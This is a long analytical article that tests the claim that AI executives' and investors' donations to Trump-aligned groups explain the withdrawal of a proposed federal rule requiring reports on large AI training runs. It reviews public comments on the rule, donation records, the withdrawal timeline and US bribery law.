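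Many supporters thought the proposal was too weak, and a common request was a way for employees to contact BIS directly. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI abilities, wanted employees to be able to tell BIS when their employer's reports were misleading, with protection from retaliation. It also wanted BIS to choose employees from a company roster each quarter and interview them. *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024), submitted on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, similarly argued for a confidential channel. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* asked for a channel open to outsiders as well.

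These proposals addressed a real weakness in the rule. BIS would have relied almost entirely on what companies chose to tell it, with no obvious way to detect omissions.

Chaudhry also wanted much fuller reports of red-team testing, including raw data, odd results and anonymous profiles of the testers. Companies usually report averages, which can hide rare failures. A model that gives real help with a biological weapon in one test out of a hundred looks safe on average, but a single success could be catastrophic. The profiles would show whether the testers knew any biology and whether they had a financial interest in the company. The raw data would itself be dangerous, though, and BIS would be storing it in one place.

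Several groups worried about what might happen between quarterly reports. Encode Justice cited press reports that a leading developer had given its safety team nine days to test a model before release, and that the team later judged it unsafe. With quarterly reporting, BIS might not have heard about this for two and a half months. Encode Justice wanted BIS to be able to ask questions around the time of large training runs and releases. Chaudhry wanted companies to report unforeseen abilities within a week, and Palisade Research wanted them to report major jumps in ability with urgent defense implications within five days.

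Chaudhry proposed the most ambitious addition, a chip registry. Chipmakers would report large sales and their buyers, and data centers would report the number and type of chips they had. Security features built into the chips could later help confirm their location. BIS could have used the registry as an independent record to check companies' notices, but the registry would have applied to far more companies than the 15 or fewer that BIS expected the rule to cover.

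Chaudhry wrote that such features might eventually support licenses for using the chips, so there was some reason to fear that reporting would lead to stricter controls. Bullock, who favored the rule, called it "an important first step in the regulation of frontier models".

### Whether the companies changed their minds

OpenAI's comment on the reporting rule is weak evidence for Brewster's charge of hypocrisy, but there is better evidence elsewhere.

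In May 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate committee that regulation was "essential" and suggested a federal agency to license the most capable models. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, points out that fifteen months later OpenAI was lobbying against SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety requirements on developers of the largest models. OpenAI said such rules should come from the federal government. The following month, BIS proposed a federal rule that would have required a quarterly email, a much smaller burden than the licensing Altman had suggested. OpenAI asked for changes but did not reject the rule, which is consistent with what it had told California.

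The change is clearer after Trump took office. In proposals sent to the White House in March 2025, OpenAI (2025) asked for a voluntary partnership with the federal government and relief from burdensome state laws. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, suggested the US AI Safety Institute as the main point of contact, according to Insurance Journal (2025). The reporting rule was still on the regulatory agenda, and a voluntary partnership was an obvious alternative to it. In May, Altman told senators that requiring government approval before companies released powerful models would be "disastrous", which is hard to reconcile with his proposal for licenses two years earlier.

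By September 2026 OpenAI had changed its position again and asked Congress for mandatory national rules with independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluations before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). Those rules would go well beyond the BIS proposal, which let companies release models without waiting for approval. OpenAI's statements in 2025 are the best evidence against any claim that it has always welcomed federal regulation.

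The case against Anthropic is weaker. It first opposed SB 1047, then told California's governor that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it wasn't certain. Its comment to BIS was similarly lukewarm. It accepted the idea of the reporting rule but asked for easier terms.

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), whose founders are on Brewster's list of donors, doesn't seem to have changed its mind. a16z (2024) told SB 1047's author that the bill would hinder innovation and investment. In its recommendations for Trump's AI policy, the firm argued that the government should punish people who misuse AI instead of regulating how companies build it, and it listed reporting requirements among the burdens on startups. It therefore opposed rules like the BIS proposal in principle, although few startups could have afforded a training run large enough to report. Raw Story describes both founders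 as investors in OpenAI, which could afford one.

The industry is still divided. Kahn (2026) reports in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that the billionaires persuaded him in May 2026. In October, a month after OpenAI appealed to Congress, investors and founders at a San Francisco tech event were delighted with the White House's hands-off approach, according to ABC News' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026).

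Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, offers an explanation that fits much of OpenAI's record. On this view, the company cares most about who regulates it and prefers one national set of rules to a different set in each state. That would explain why it fought SB 1047, sought relief from state laws in 2025, and asked Congress for national rules in 2026. The BIS proposal would not have overridden any state law, so OpenAI could accept it in 2024 but had little reason to defend it once Trump took office.

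## What AI executives and investors gave, and when

Brewster's third premise, that AI executives and investors gave millions to groups supporting Trump, is true. MAGA Inc.'s filings and news reports about them confirm three of the four gifts he lists and support only part of the fourth, from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Together, the gifts made up about a seventh of what MAGA Inc. raised in 2025.

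### Checking the four gifts

MAGA Inc.'s *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2025) covers January to June of that year. As Brewster wrote, the committee listed $5 million from Tools for Humanity on January 14 and $5 million from Elon Musk on June 27. It listed a combined $6 million, not $9 million, from Andreessen and Horowitz. Each man gave $500,000 in early February and $2.5 million on March 31.

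Brewster's link for the $9 million leads to a search covering the whole 2025–26 election cycle, so the other $3 million may have arrived after June 2025. If so, the total is right, but almost half of it is misdated, because only $5 million came in March.

The Brockmans gave after that filing period ended. Bloomberg's *Schwarzman, OpenAI's Brockman Boost $102 Million Trump War Chest* (2026) reported on January 2 that Greg Brockman had given $25 million. *OpenAI's president is a Trump mega-donor*, a news story from the same period, reports that he and his wife Anna gave the money together in September 2025. The public therefore learned of the largest gift on Brewster's list about three months after the couple made it, when the reporting rule was already off the agenda.

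With the lower figure for Andreessen and Horowitz, the four entries add up to $41 million instead of $44 million.

The table below also covers the 2024 campaign and the inaugural fund. Those figures come mainly from Massoglia's *Money in Politics Roundup* (2025) and two Public Citizen reports, *Big Tech Embraces Trump* and Claypool's *Robo-Trump* (2025). Massoglia wrote for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that favors tighter campaign finance rules, and Public Citizen is a consumer group that is very critical of the tech industry. The table also adds two donors to MAGA Inc. who aren't among Brewster's four entries, the chipmaker AMD and Asha Jadeja, a venture capitalist and early Google investor whose gift appears in a news item from the crypto exchange MEXC.

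| Date | Donor | Amount | Recipient | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Elon Musk | About $290 million | Groups backing Trump and other Republicans | Public Citizen |
| 2024 | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | $7 million together | Right for America, a pro-Trump group | Massoglia |
| December 2024 (announced) | Sam Altman | $1 million | Inaugural fund | Public Citizen |
| Around January 2025 | Amazon, Google, Meta and Nvidia | $1 million each | Inaugural fund | Massoglia |
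| Around January 2025 | Microsoft | $750,000 or $1 million | Inaugural fund | Massoglia; Claypool |
| January 14, 2025 | Tools for Humanity | $5 million | MAGA Inc. | MAGA Inc. |
| January 14, 2025 | AMD | $1 million | MAGA Inc. | MAGA Inc. |
| February 3 and 4, 2025 | Andreessen and Horowitz | $500,000 each | MAGA Inc. | MAGA Inc. |
| March 31, 2025 | Andreessen and Horowitz | $2.5 million each | MAGA Inc. | MAGA Inc. |
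| June 27, 2025 | Elon Musk | $5 million | MAGA Inc. | MAGA Inc. |
| September 2025 | Greg and Anna Brockman | $25 million together | MAGA Inc. | Bloomberg; Raw Story |
| Second half of 2025 | Asha Jadeja | $5 million | MAGA Inc. | MEXC |

The donations behind Raw Story's headline figure of $50 million can't be identified with confidence. Brewster's four entries fall $6 million short. Adding inauguration gifts of $1 million each from Altman, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia gives exactly $50 million, if Microsoft gave the larger of the two reported sums. Adding the donations from AMD and Jadeja instead also gives $50 million. Or the headline writer may have rounded up. The total can't include Musk's spending on the 2024 election, which was several times larger than $50 million.

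### The election and the inauguration

Musk's 2024 spending was about seven times the four later gifts combined. He endorsed Trump in July 2024, two months before BIS proposed the reporting rule, so the proposal can't have been his original reason for supporting him, although Biden's executive order was already in force.

Andreessen and Horowitz announced their support for Trump the same month. On a podcast explaining the decision, they complained about Biden's policies on cryptocurrency, AI and taxes. By Public Citizen's count, Horowitz gave $2.5 million to a super PAC backing Trump and later gave $2.5 million to one backing Kamala Harris.

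Several other tech investors gave smaller sums. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, and Antonio Gracias, a SpaceX board member, each gave $1 million to Musk's America PAC. The venture capitalist David Sacks gave $400,000 to pro-Trump super PACs and hosted a fundraiser that raised $12 million. Trump then made him the White House's adviser on AI and crypto. That post probably gave him more influence over AI policy than a large donation to MAGA Inc. would have.

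Altman gave to Trump later than these donors. He had given six-figure sums to support Biden's 2020 campaign and Senate Democrats, and his $1 million for the inauguration was his largest direct political contribution, according to Massoglia.

The big AI companies gave in their own names to the inaugural fund. Public Citizen counted $35 million from technology companies and executives, excluding crypto, or about 15% of the record $239 million total. That count includes companies such as Uber that are only loosely connected with AI. Anthropic is at the bottom of Claypool's combined list of gifts to the inauguration and Trump's new White House ballroom, with $50,000.

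Some companies have also paid for Trump's other projects. Google is putting $22 million toward the ballroom to settle a lawsuit Trump filed after YouTube suspended him, and Meta is giving $22 million to his presidential library, also under a settlement. Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia have pledged undisclosed amounts for the ballroom. Both settlement payments were larger than any AI company's gift to the inaugural fund, though a payment that ends a lawsuit isn't an ordinary donation.

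### How much of MAGA Inc.'s money came from AI

MAGA Inc. is closer to Trump than most super PACs are to the politicians they support. It registered in November 2024, right after he won, and he has since told reporters that its funds are "my money that I control". In its *Complaint* (2026), Campaign Legal Center asked the FEC to act because federal officeholders may not control a committee that takes unlimited donations. Whether or not Trump broke the law, his remarks make it reasonable to treat a gift to MAGA Inc. as a gift to his own political operation.

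The committee took in $176.9 million in the first half of 2025. Tools for Humanity, Andreessen, Horowitz and Musk gave $16 million of this, or 9%. The Brockmans' gift was nearly a quarter of the $102 million that Bloomberg reported for the second half.

The $41 million was about 14% of MAGA Inc.'s receipts for the whole of 2025. PaidForPolitics' *Who funds MAGA INC.?*, a page on a website that compiles election filings, puts the committee's receipts from January 2025 to mid-October 2026 at $449.4 million. About $160 million of that came in 2026, according to the running totals in the committee's December 2026 filing (MAGA Inc.'s *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026)). That leaves about $289 million for 2025.

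The percentage depends on who counts as an AI donor. Adding AMD and Jadeja raises it to 16%, and adding Jeff Yass raises it to about 22%. Yass is a major investor in ByteDance, which develops large AI models but is better known for TikTok. He gave MAGA Inc. $16 million in the first half of 2025 (Crosby and Sims, *How MAGA Inc. raised so much money*, 2026). His obvious interest was the law that would have banned TikTok in the United States, so the lower figures are more relevant to the reporting rule.

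All of these percentages could be too low, because in June 2025 MAGA Inc. received $13.75 million from Securing American Greatness, a pro-Trump nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors.

AI donations stood out less in the first half of 2025 than Brewster's list might suggest, because other industries also gave large sums. The pipeline company Energy Transfer and its chairman, Kelcy Warren, each gave $12.5 million in February, for a combined $25 million, the same amount as the Brockmans' gift. Nine crypto companies together gave more than $23 million in those six months, including $10 million from Foris DAX, which operates the exchange Crypto.com. UnitedHealthcare gave $5 million on the same day as Tools for Humanity. Crypto.com is the committee's largest donor overall, having given $35 million by September 2026.

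The Brockmans' gift was the largest that Bloomberg reported for the second half of 2025, and the couple had never made political donations on anything like this scale.

Some AI donors kept giving to Republicans in 2026. Public Citizen put spending by Musk and his companies for the 2026 elections at $70 million, far more than the $5 million he gave MAGA Inc. in June 2025. MAGA Inc. received nothing from AI donors in July 2026, when its only donors were a private prison company's subsidiary and the sugar producer Florida Crystals (MAGA Inc.'s *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) for that month).

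### Companies and individuals

Tools for Humanity gave $5 million of the $41 million, the only part that came from a company. Andreessen, Horowitz, Musk and the Brockmans gave the other $36 million as individuals. OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic do not appear on MAGA Inc.'s list of donors for the first half of 2025.

People close to OpenAI gave MAGA Inc. $30 million, so it's inaccurate to write that OpenAI did. A company isn't responsible for everything its president does with his own fortune. But Brockman's fortune depends heavily on OpenAI, and an official who sees his name on a check will think of the company.

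Tools for Humanity fits Brewster's argument poorly. The company makes a device that scans people's irises to prove they are human, and it is behind the cryptocurrency Worldcoin. It was very unlikely to train a model near the rule's threshold of 10^26 operations, so it had little reason of its own to care about the rule. The gift makes more sense as Altman's attempt to win goodwill for all his businesses, or as a crypto company's gift to a president who had promised to help the crypto industry. As of October 2025, the gift was the only contribution the company had disclosed in federal filings.

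Of the people who made the four gifts, only Musk and Brockman ran companies likely to train models above the threshold. Andreessen and Horowitz had an indirect interest through their firm's investments, including its stake in OpenAI.

### Why they gave

No donor is on record saying they gave money to stop the reporting rule. Altman explained his inaugural gift by saying that Trump would lead the country into the age of AI and that he was "eager to support his efforts to ensure America stays ahead". That explanation, like Perplexity's about being a good partner, is general enough to fit almost any motive.

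Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, said around the time of the inauguration that Trump seemed to have a lot of energy for reducing regulation and that he would help, because "we do have too much regulation in this country". But Bezos was talking about regulation in general, and Amazon, which gave to the inaugural fund, isn't on Brewster's list.

Brockman had not commented on his support for Trump when his $25 million donation became public, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman donates $25 million to Trump's MAGA Inc*. The site pointed to what the AI industry stood to gain from Trump's plans, especially federal rules that would replace state ones.

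State AI laws were a much bigger issue for the industry in 2025 than the reporting rule. That year Republicans in Congress tried and failed to use Trump's budget bill to block states from regulating AI. Massoglia found that Altman's smaller gifts in 2025 included the legal maximum to Thom Tillis, the only senator who didn't vote to take the measure out of the bill, and to Brett Guthrie, a House committee chairman who backed it. A gift of a few thousand dollars can't buy much, but a donor's choice of individual members of Congress reveals more about his priorities than a large check to the president's super PAC.

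OpenAI's official requests were similar. The priorities it took to the White House in March 2025 included relief from state laws, "balanced" export controls, permission to learn from copyrighted material, help with infrastructure and more government use of AI, according to *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a profile of OpenAI's Chris Lehane by the Revolving Door Project, which tracks corporate influence on the executive branch. That summary doesn't mention the reporting rule.

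OpenAI also wanted the president's support for its data centers. The day after the inauguration, Altman stood beside Trump to announce Stargate, a $500 billion plan to build data centers. In 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply AI to the Pentagon after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

Andreessen and Horowitz have large investments in crypto. In the 2024 election cycle they gave $70 million to crypto super PACs such as Fairshake, ten times what they gave Right for America. Crypto companies wanted friendlier financial regulators, so the two men would have had good reason to support Trump even if nobody had proposed to regulate AI.

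Musk's $5 million gift in June 2025 is the hardest to connect with AI policy. His rocket company, SpaceX, depends heavily on government contracts, and he gave the money during a public feud with the president. The Brennan Center notes that he gave it shortly after expressing regret over the feud, then attacked Trump's budget bill again within days. The gift looks more like an attempt to repair the relationship than a payment for any one policy.

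AMD and Nvidia sell the chips that AI companies use to train their models, and both need BIS's permission to export their most advanced products to China. If either company gave money to influence BIS, it was probably thinking about billions of dollars in export sales rather than the quarterly emails that the reporting rule would have required from its customers.

All these interests make it harder to tell what any one gift was for. The reporting rule could still have been a motive, since a donor can want several things at once and general goodwill helps with all of them.

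### Leading the Future and its rivals

In August 2025 a group of AI investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs and nonprofits that supports candidates who favor light regulation of AI. Andreessen and Horowitz pledged $50 million and the Brockmans another $50 million. By July 2026 the Brockmans had given $25 million, roughly a third of the network's funding. They gave a separate $25 million to MAGA Inc.

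MAGA Inc. supports Trump and the candidates he wants. Its outside spending on the 2026 congressional races came to $44.1 million, including $30.1 million against James Talarico, the Democrat who won the Senate race in Texas. Leading the Future chooses candidates from both parties, mainly by their views on AI. Revolving Door Project reported that by July 2026 the group had spent more than $15 million in ten Democratic House races through a super PAC called Think Big, and more than $8 million in 18 Republican races through another called American Mission.

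Leading the Future spent over $8 million to defeat its best-known target, Alex Bores, a New York legislator who ran for Congress on AI safety. He lost the Democratic primary by just over 4,000 votes. A donor who wanted to punish supporters of AI regulation could do so much more directly through this network than through MAGA Inc.

OpenAI said in June 2026 that it does not direct Leading the Future's activities or have visibility into its operations. Revolving Door Project doubts this, citing a Wall Street Journal report that Lehane took part in early conversations about the need to shape industry-friendly policies. But Lehane could have helped start the network without having any say in how it now spends its money.

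Meta pledged tens of millions of dollars to each of two groups of its own, one for California and one for state races around the country.

In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, which backs candidates who want stronger AI safeguards. Campaign Legal Center includes Anthropic among the donors behind its total of more than $180 million, so not all of that money was given to oppose regulation. Some of the groups in the total are trying to defeat each other's candidates.

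Several AI investors are major Democratic donors. Claypool lists $50 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, and $31.5 million from Reid Hoffman, an early backer of OpenAI. Claypool found that 74% of the $764.5 million that big tech executives and investors gave or pledged during the 2024 election cycle and in 2025 favored Republicans. But Musk accounts for almost half of the total, and without him the Republican share falls to about 52%. Even 52% is probably too high, because Claypool counts all of Andreessen's $93.6 million as Republican, although much of it was given or pledged to crypto and AI groups that support candidates from both parties.

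## How the rule came to be withdrawn

Brewster's fourth premise, that the Trump administration ended the proposed rule, is correct. The date officials decided to end it is less clear. Trump revoked the executive order behind the rule on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, but the administration reportedly did not withdraw the rule until December 2025.

### The last months under Biden

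BIS stopped taking comments on October 11, 2024, which left little time to finish the rule before Trump took office 101 days later. BIS had also classed the rule as a "significant regulatory action", so it would have had to send the final version to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office that reviews new rules.

Biden's order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports. BIS met that deadline with its January 2024 survey, so it had some reason not to hurry the rule.

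BIS placed the rule at the "Final Rule Stage" in the fall 2024 Unified Agenda, the last under Biden, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews New Emerging Tech Controls, AI Chip Rule*. The trade newsletter listed about 35 BIS rules at that stage, so the placement is weak evidence that the rule was close to completion. The Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* described four other rules as BIS's most important for fiscal year 2025, including one on automated machines for making peptides, the short chains of amino acids used in many drugs.

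The list of four is a poor guide to what BIS meant to finish, though, because it also left out a long, complicated rule on AI chip exports, which BIS sent for review in early December 2024 and issued in January. Biden's officials could evidently complete a major AI rule before the inauguration, and they put the chip rule ahead of the reporting rule.

Finishing the reporting rule might also have backfired. Under the Congressional Review Act, Congress can overturn a recent final rule by simple majorities if the president signs the resolution. The agency then can't issue a substantially similar rule unless Congress passes a new law allowing it. Republicans controlled both houses from January 2025 and could have overturned a reporting rule finished that winter. Because BIS never finished the rule, a later administration can propose it again. It is unclear whether anyone at BIS considered this.

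### What Trump revoked, and what he left alone

Trump's order of January 20 revoked 78 of Biden's executive orders and memoranda, including Executive Order 14110. It gave only general reasons for the revocations, none specific to AI. The same day, Trump told agencies not to issue any new rule without approval from an official he had appointed. Incoming presidents usually do this, and it meant that career staff at BIS couldn't finish the rule on their own.

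Three days later Trump signed a separate order on AI, which came closer to giving a reason by describing existing AI policies as "barriers to American AI innovation". He told three White House advisers, including his former fundraiser David Sacks, to work with the agencies to immediately review everything the government had done under Biden's order. Agencies had to suspend, revise or rescind any action the reviewers found to conflict with the new goal of American AI dominance, as far as the law allowed.

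The reporting rule was an obvious candidate because BIS had written it to carry out Biden's order. But Trump's order did not name it, and the White House does not appear to have published a list of what the review found.

A third order, signed on January 31, made it harder to issue new rules in general. It requires the government to identify at least ten existing regulations to eliminate for each new one, as the Regulatory Information Service Center's *Introduction to the Unified Agenda of Federal Regulatory and Deregulatory Actions-2026* (2026) explains. The order exempts rules on national security, and BIS had justified the reporting rule almost entirely on those grounds, so an administration that wanted the rule might have been able to use the exemption.

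When Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, Commerce no longer had to require reports from AI developers. The revocation did not cancel the proposed rule or erase its docket, and BIS did not have to withdraw the proposal that day.

It did not end any quarterly reporting either, because none had begun. Some accounts are imprecise about this, including *Three Calls Killed America's Latest AI Safety Order*, a newsletter article on a later AI order, which refers to "the reporting requirements President Trump had revoked on his first day back in office". The day is right, but Trump revoked an instruction to impose requirements, not the requirements themselves. The only compulsory reports BIS is known to have collected under Biden's order were the answers to its 2024 survey.

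### The legal power that survived

In the Federal Register, BIS cited the Defense Production Act, Executive Order 13603 and Executive Order 14110 as its authority for the rule. Of these, Trump revoked only Executive Order 14110. President Obama signed Executive Order 13603 in 2012 to delegate many of the president's powers under the act to federal departments. Commerce received the power to demand information from companies and passed it to BIS.

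BIS could probably have continued without Biden's Executive Order 14110, but it would have had to rewrite parts of the rule. It had told the public that the order "dictated" much of the information companies would report. Without the order, BIS would have had to justify asking for that information as its own choice. This would not have required a completely new argument, because most of its explanation was already about national defense.

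In practice, this legal freedom made little difference. The power to demand information belongs to the president, and BIS only exercises it on his behalf. No agency head appointed by Trump was likely to use it for a Biden policy that Trump had just repudiated. But BIS still had the authority, so the administration can't be defended on the grounds that revoking the order legally forced BIS to drop the rule.

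The information-gathering power in section 705 of the act is temporary and was due to expire on September 30, 2025, unless Congress renewed it. The official records of the rule do not show whether the power was in force in December. If it had lapsed, BIS could not have relied on it to issue a final rule that month, which would be an innocent explanation for the timing of the withdrawal.

A lapse in the act would not be a very convincing reason for withdrawing the rule. Congress has renewed the act dozens of times, and an agency can leave a proposal pending while it waits for a renewal. BIS also didn't adopt the rule during the more than eight months under Trump, from late January through September, when the power was definitely in force.

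The Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* for 2026 still describes surveys of the defense industrial base as part of BIS's work. The same sentence appears in the last statement under Biden, so officials may have copied it, and it may not show that the department thinks it has the power to conduct them.

### A year on the agenda

The second Trump administration published its first Unified Agenda on September 4, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Second Trump Administration Releases First Unified Agenda, Listing Upcoming Regulations* (2025). A new president's first agenda is a natural place to withdraw rules inherited from the previous administration. The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration and the Unified Agenda* reports that Trump's first agenda, in 2017, listed 469 withdrawn actions.

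BIS still listed the reporting rule at the Final Rule Stage in the September 2025 edition of its regulatory agenda, where Biden's officials had left it, as Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* shows.

This agenda entry is the best evidence that the rule was still under consideration in the fall of 2025, but it is not strong. The Final Rule Stage covers cases where an agency plans to publish a final rule "or to take other final action as the next step", which could include dropping the rule. Agencies also leave old entries in the agenda for years. For example, BIS still listed a rule on brain-computer interfaces that it had first raised for public comment in 2021.

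According to Raw Story, Brewster wrote that the reporting rule "remained under consideration through December 2025". The agenda shows only that BIS had not yet removed the rule, not that anyone was considering it.

The next edition did not come out until July 3, 2026. *The 2026 Unified Agenda* (2026), from the American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, describes it as in effect the fall 2025 and spring 2026 editions combined. *Trump's 2026 Unified Agenda* (2026), from the GW Regulatory Studies Center, also concludes that the administration apparently chose to publish only one agenda for the year.

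The Lever links to the withdrawn rule's entry in this July edition. The withdrawal is dated December 2025, but the government published no agenda that month, so the date probably comes from the entry's timetable, where agencies record each step a rule goes through. Anyone following the rule through the agenda would have learned of the withdrawal about seven months late, which may be why The Lever's story didn't appear until September 2026.

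The December date might be an accident of scheduling. The entry's web address includes the number 202510, which suggests that the government originally planned this edition for October 2025. If so, agencies were probably updating their entries that fall, and someone at BIS may have marked the rule as withdrawn during a routine cleanup.

Other withdrawals in the same edition fit this explanation. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket* lists several rules that Commerce also withdrew, including the rule on brain-computer interfaces, one on how to end certain tariff investigations, and one on who is responsible for the paperwork when a foreign buyer arranges the shipping. All three had been on BIS's agenda under both presidents, and AI donors had no obvious interest in any of them. This makes the withdrawal of the reporting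 rule look less like a special favor, though it doesn't show why BIS dropped it.

### No announcement and no stated reason

BIS does not appear to have announced the withdrawal or given a reason for it. Commerce's 2026 statement of priorities does not mention the rule. Searches of the Federal Register for the rule's identification number, 0694-AJ55, return the proposal but no withdrawal notice, although they could have missed a notice filed under a different heading.

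The administration came closest to explaining the withdrawal in what it wrote about Biden's order as a whole, in the January 23 order and the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025. The Action Plan described revoking Biden's order as a step toward freeing companies from red tape. These documents explain why the administration would not have wanted the rule, but not why BIS withdrew it in December rather than in March or August.

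Agencies often publish a notice when they withdraw a proposal, and courts occasionally require a proper explanation. In 2004 a federal appeals court ruled that the Labor Department had not adequately explained why it dropped a proposed rule on air quality in mines. Miners can show that the lack of such a rule harms them, but it is harder to see who could sue over missing AI reports that only the government would have read.

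For a rule that was never in force, "scrapped" can mean revoking the order behind it, stopping work on it, marking it as withdrawn in the agenda, or publishing a formal notice. None of these steps would have immediately changed what AI companies had to do, and BIS could start again with a new proposal after any of them.

### Two chip rules that are easy to confuse with it

BIS also dropped two other AI rules under Trump, both on exports of the chips used to train and run AI models. News stories describe all three rules in similar language.

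The first rule was the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) finished in the last days of Biden's presidency. It tightened controls on exports of advanced chips and added a new control on exporting the weights of some AI models. BIS issued it as an interim final rule, which can take effect before the agency considers public comments. Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of it. Two days before the deadline, BIS announced in a press release that it would not enforce the framework and planned to rescind it.

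In May 2026, GAO, Congress's watchdog agency, concluded that the press release was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act, so Commerce should have submitted it to Congress (*U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, 2026). In its 2026 statement, published with the July agenda, Commerce still described the formal rescission as a step BIS was going to take.

The second was a draft meant to replace that framework. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reported that it would have required US approval for exports of AI chips to anywhere in the world. According to Reuters' *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*, a notice that the draft was under review went up on OIRA's website on February 26, 2026. Commerce withdrew the draft on March 13. A US official played down the withdrawal,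 telling Reuters that the "supposed rule was always a draft and remains a draft".

| | Reporting rule | Chip export framework | Draft replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Reports on large training runs and computing clusters | Exports of advanced chips and some model weights | Exports of AI chips |
| Furthest stage | Proposed rule, September 2024 | Interim final rule, January 2025 | Draft under review within the government, February 2026 |
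| What happened to it | BIS withdrew it, reportedly in December 2025 | BIS said in May 2025 that it would not enforce it, and in 2026 was still planning to rescind it formally | Commerce withdrew it in March 2026 |

The administration treated the chip framework, which was about to bind companies, differently from the reporting rule. It had to act on the framework before the compliance deadline, so it made a public announcement, and more than a year later it still had formal steps to complete. BIS could end the reporting rule by changing a database entry.

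### January or December?

The formal withdrawal came in December 2025, but the administration had probably decided against the rule in January. Trump had promised during the campaign to repeal Biden's order, and he did so within hours of taking office. The January 23 order then directed agencies to undo whatever remained of it that conflicted with the new policy. There is no public sign that BIS worked on the rule afterward, and in July the White House still presented the end of Biden's order as an achievement.

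The main evidence that officials decided against the rule in December, rather than January, is that they didn't list it as withdrawn in the September agenda. They could have done so if they had firmly decided in January. Some of them might also have wanted to keep a narrower version, since the rule's national defense aims suited a president who wanted the United States to lead the world in AI. Until BIS withdrew the proposal, it could have adopted an amended version without starting the procedure again.

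This is possible but unlikely, though a single document could change the picture. 

An email or draft showing that BIS was still preparing a final rule in the summer of 2025 would mean the decision was still open when the Brockmans gave their $25 million that September. Without such evidence, the September entry seems more likely to reflect neglect than indecision.

The choice of date also determines whether Brewster's phrase "within a year" is correct. The formal withdrawal came more than a year after the proposal. The phrase is correct if the rule effectively ended in January 2025, but that was before most of the money on Brewster's list arrived.

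## What it means to link a donation to a decision

Brewster's fifth premise is that the money helps explain the end of the reporting rule. Whether that is true depends partly on what counts as a link, a word journalists use for anything from a coincidence of dates to a bribe.

### Five meanings of "link"

From weakest to strongest, someone who links a gift to a decision may mean that:

1. The gift came before the decision. Two dates are enough to show this, though the date of a decision can be hard to pin down if officials made up their minds long before they announced anything.
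2. The donor and the official already agreed. Donors often give because they like what an official plans to do anyway. The evidence has to come from before the gift, such as the official's campaign promises and the donor's earlier statements.
3. The gift bought access, meaning a meeting, a dinner or a returned phone call that the donor would not otherwise have had. Calendars, visitor logs and invitations can show this.
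4. The gift changed the decision. Without the money, the official would have decided differently, or later, or on other terms. This takes a comparison, either between drafts written before and after the gift or between donors and similar people who gave nothing.
5. The donor and the official exchanged one for the other. This takes evidence of the terms, usually from messages, recordings or the testimony of someone involved.

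These claims are ordered by seriousness, but a stronger claim doesn't always include the weaker ones. An official who sells a decision he would have made anyway is still taking a bribe. In an exchange, the gift can also come after the decision. And a gift can change a decision without any exchange, if the official hopes the donor will give again.

Of the stronger claims, the easiest to document is that a donation bought access, because invitations sometimes have a price. The crypto investor Eric Schiermeyer got a dinner with Trump at Mar-a-Lago "in exchange for donations" of $1 million to MAGA Inc., according to Revolving Door Project's *Week 29*.

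Extremity Care, which sells skin substitutes for treating wounds, gave MAGA Inc. $5 million, and its co-founder attended a fundraising dinner that Trump hosted at Mar-a-Lago. The next day, according to a New York Times report cited by Public Citizen, Trump shared the company's flyer against price caps on its product. This is much better evidence than timing alone because it connects the donor, the official and a particular policy within about a day, but it doesn't show that the gift changed the government's decision. The administration delayed Medicare limits on such products in April 2025, then adopted a payment change that November which it expected to cut spending on them by nearly 90%. If the donation had any effect, it may have been only a delay of a few months.

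A donor's past giving can help show whether a donation reflects more than political agreement. Before UnitedHealthcare gave MAGA Inc. $5 million, its largest political donation had been $200,000, according to the Brennan Center. A 25-fold increase is hard to explain by agreement alone, although it doesn't show which decision the company had in mind.

### What US law prohibits

The federal bribery statute makes it a crime for an official to corruptly accept anything of value in return for being influenced in an official act. The maximum sentence is 15 years in prison. The money can go to another person or organization, so a gift to a super PAC could in principle be a bribe.

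The same statute covers illegal gratuities, which are rewards for an official act and require no agreement. The maximum sentence is two years. But the official has to accept a gratuity personally, so prosecutors would struggle to apply this offense to a donation to a political committee.

The Supreme Court's decision in *McCormick v. United States* (1991) gives campaign contributions extra protection. Robert McCormick, a West Virginia legislator, had supported a program that let foreign-trained doctors practice without passing the state's licensing exam. During his 1984 campaign, he told the doctors' lobbyist that the race was expensive and that he had heard nothing from them. He then received several cash payments, and the next year he sponsored a bill they wanted. The Court overturned his extortion conviction, holding that when a payment is a campaign contribution, prosecutors have to prove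 that the official made an explicit promise in return.

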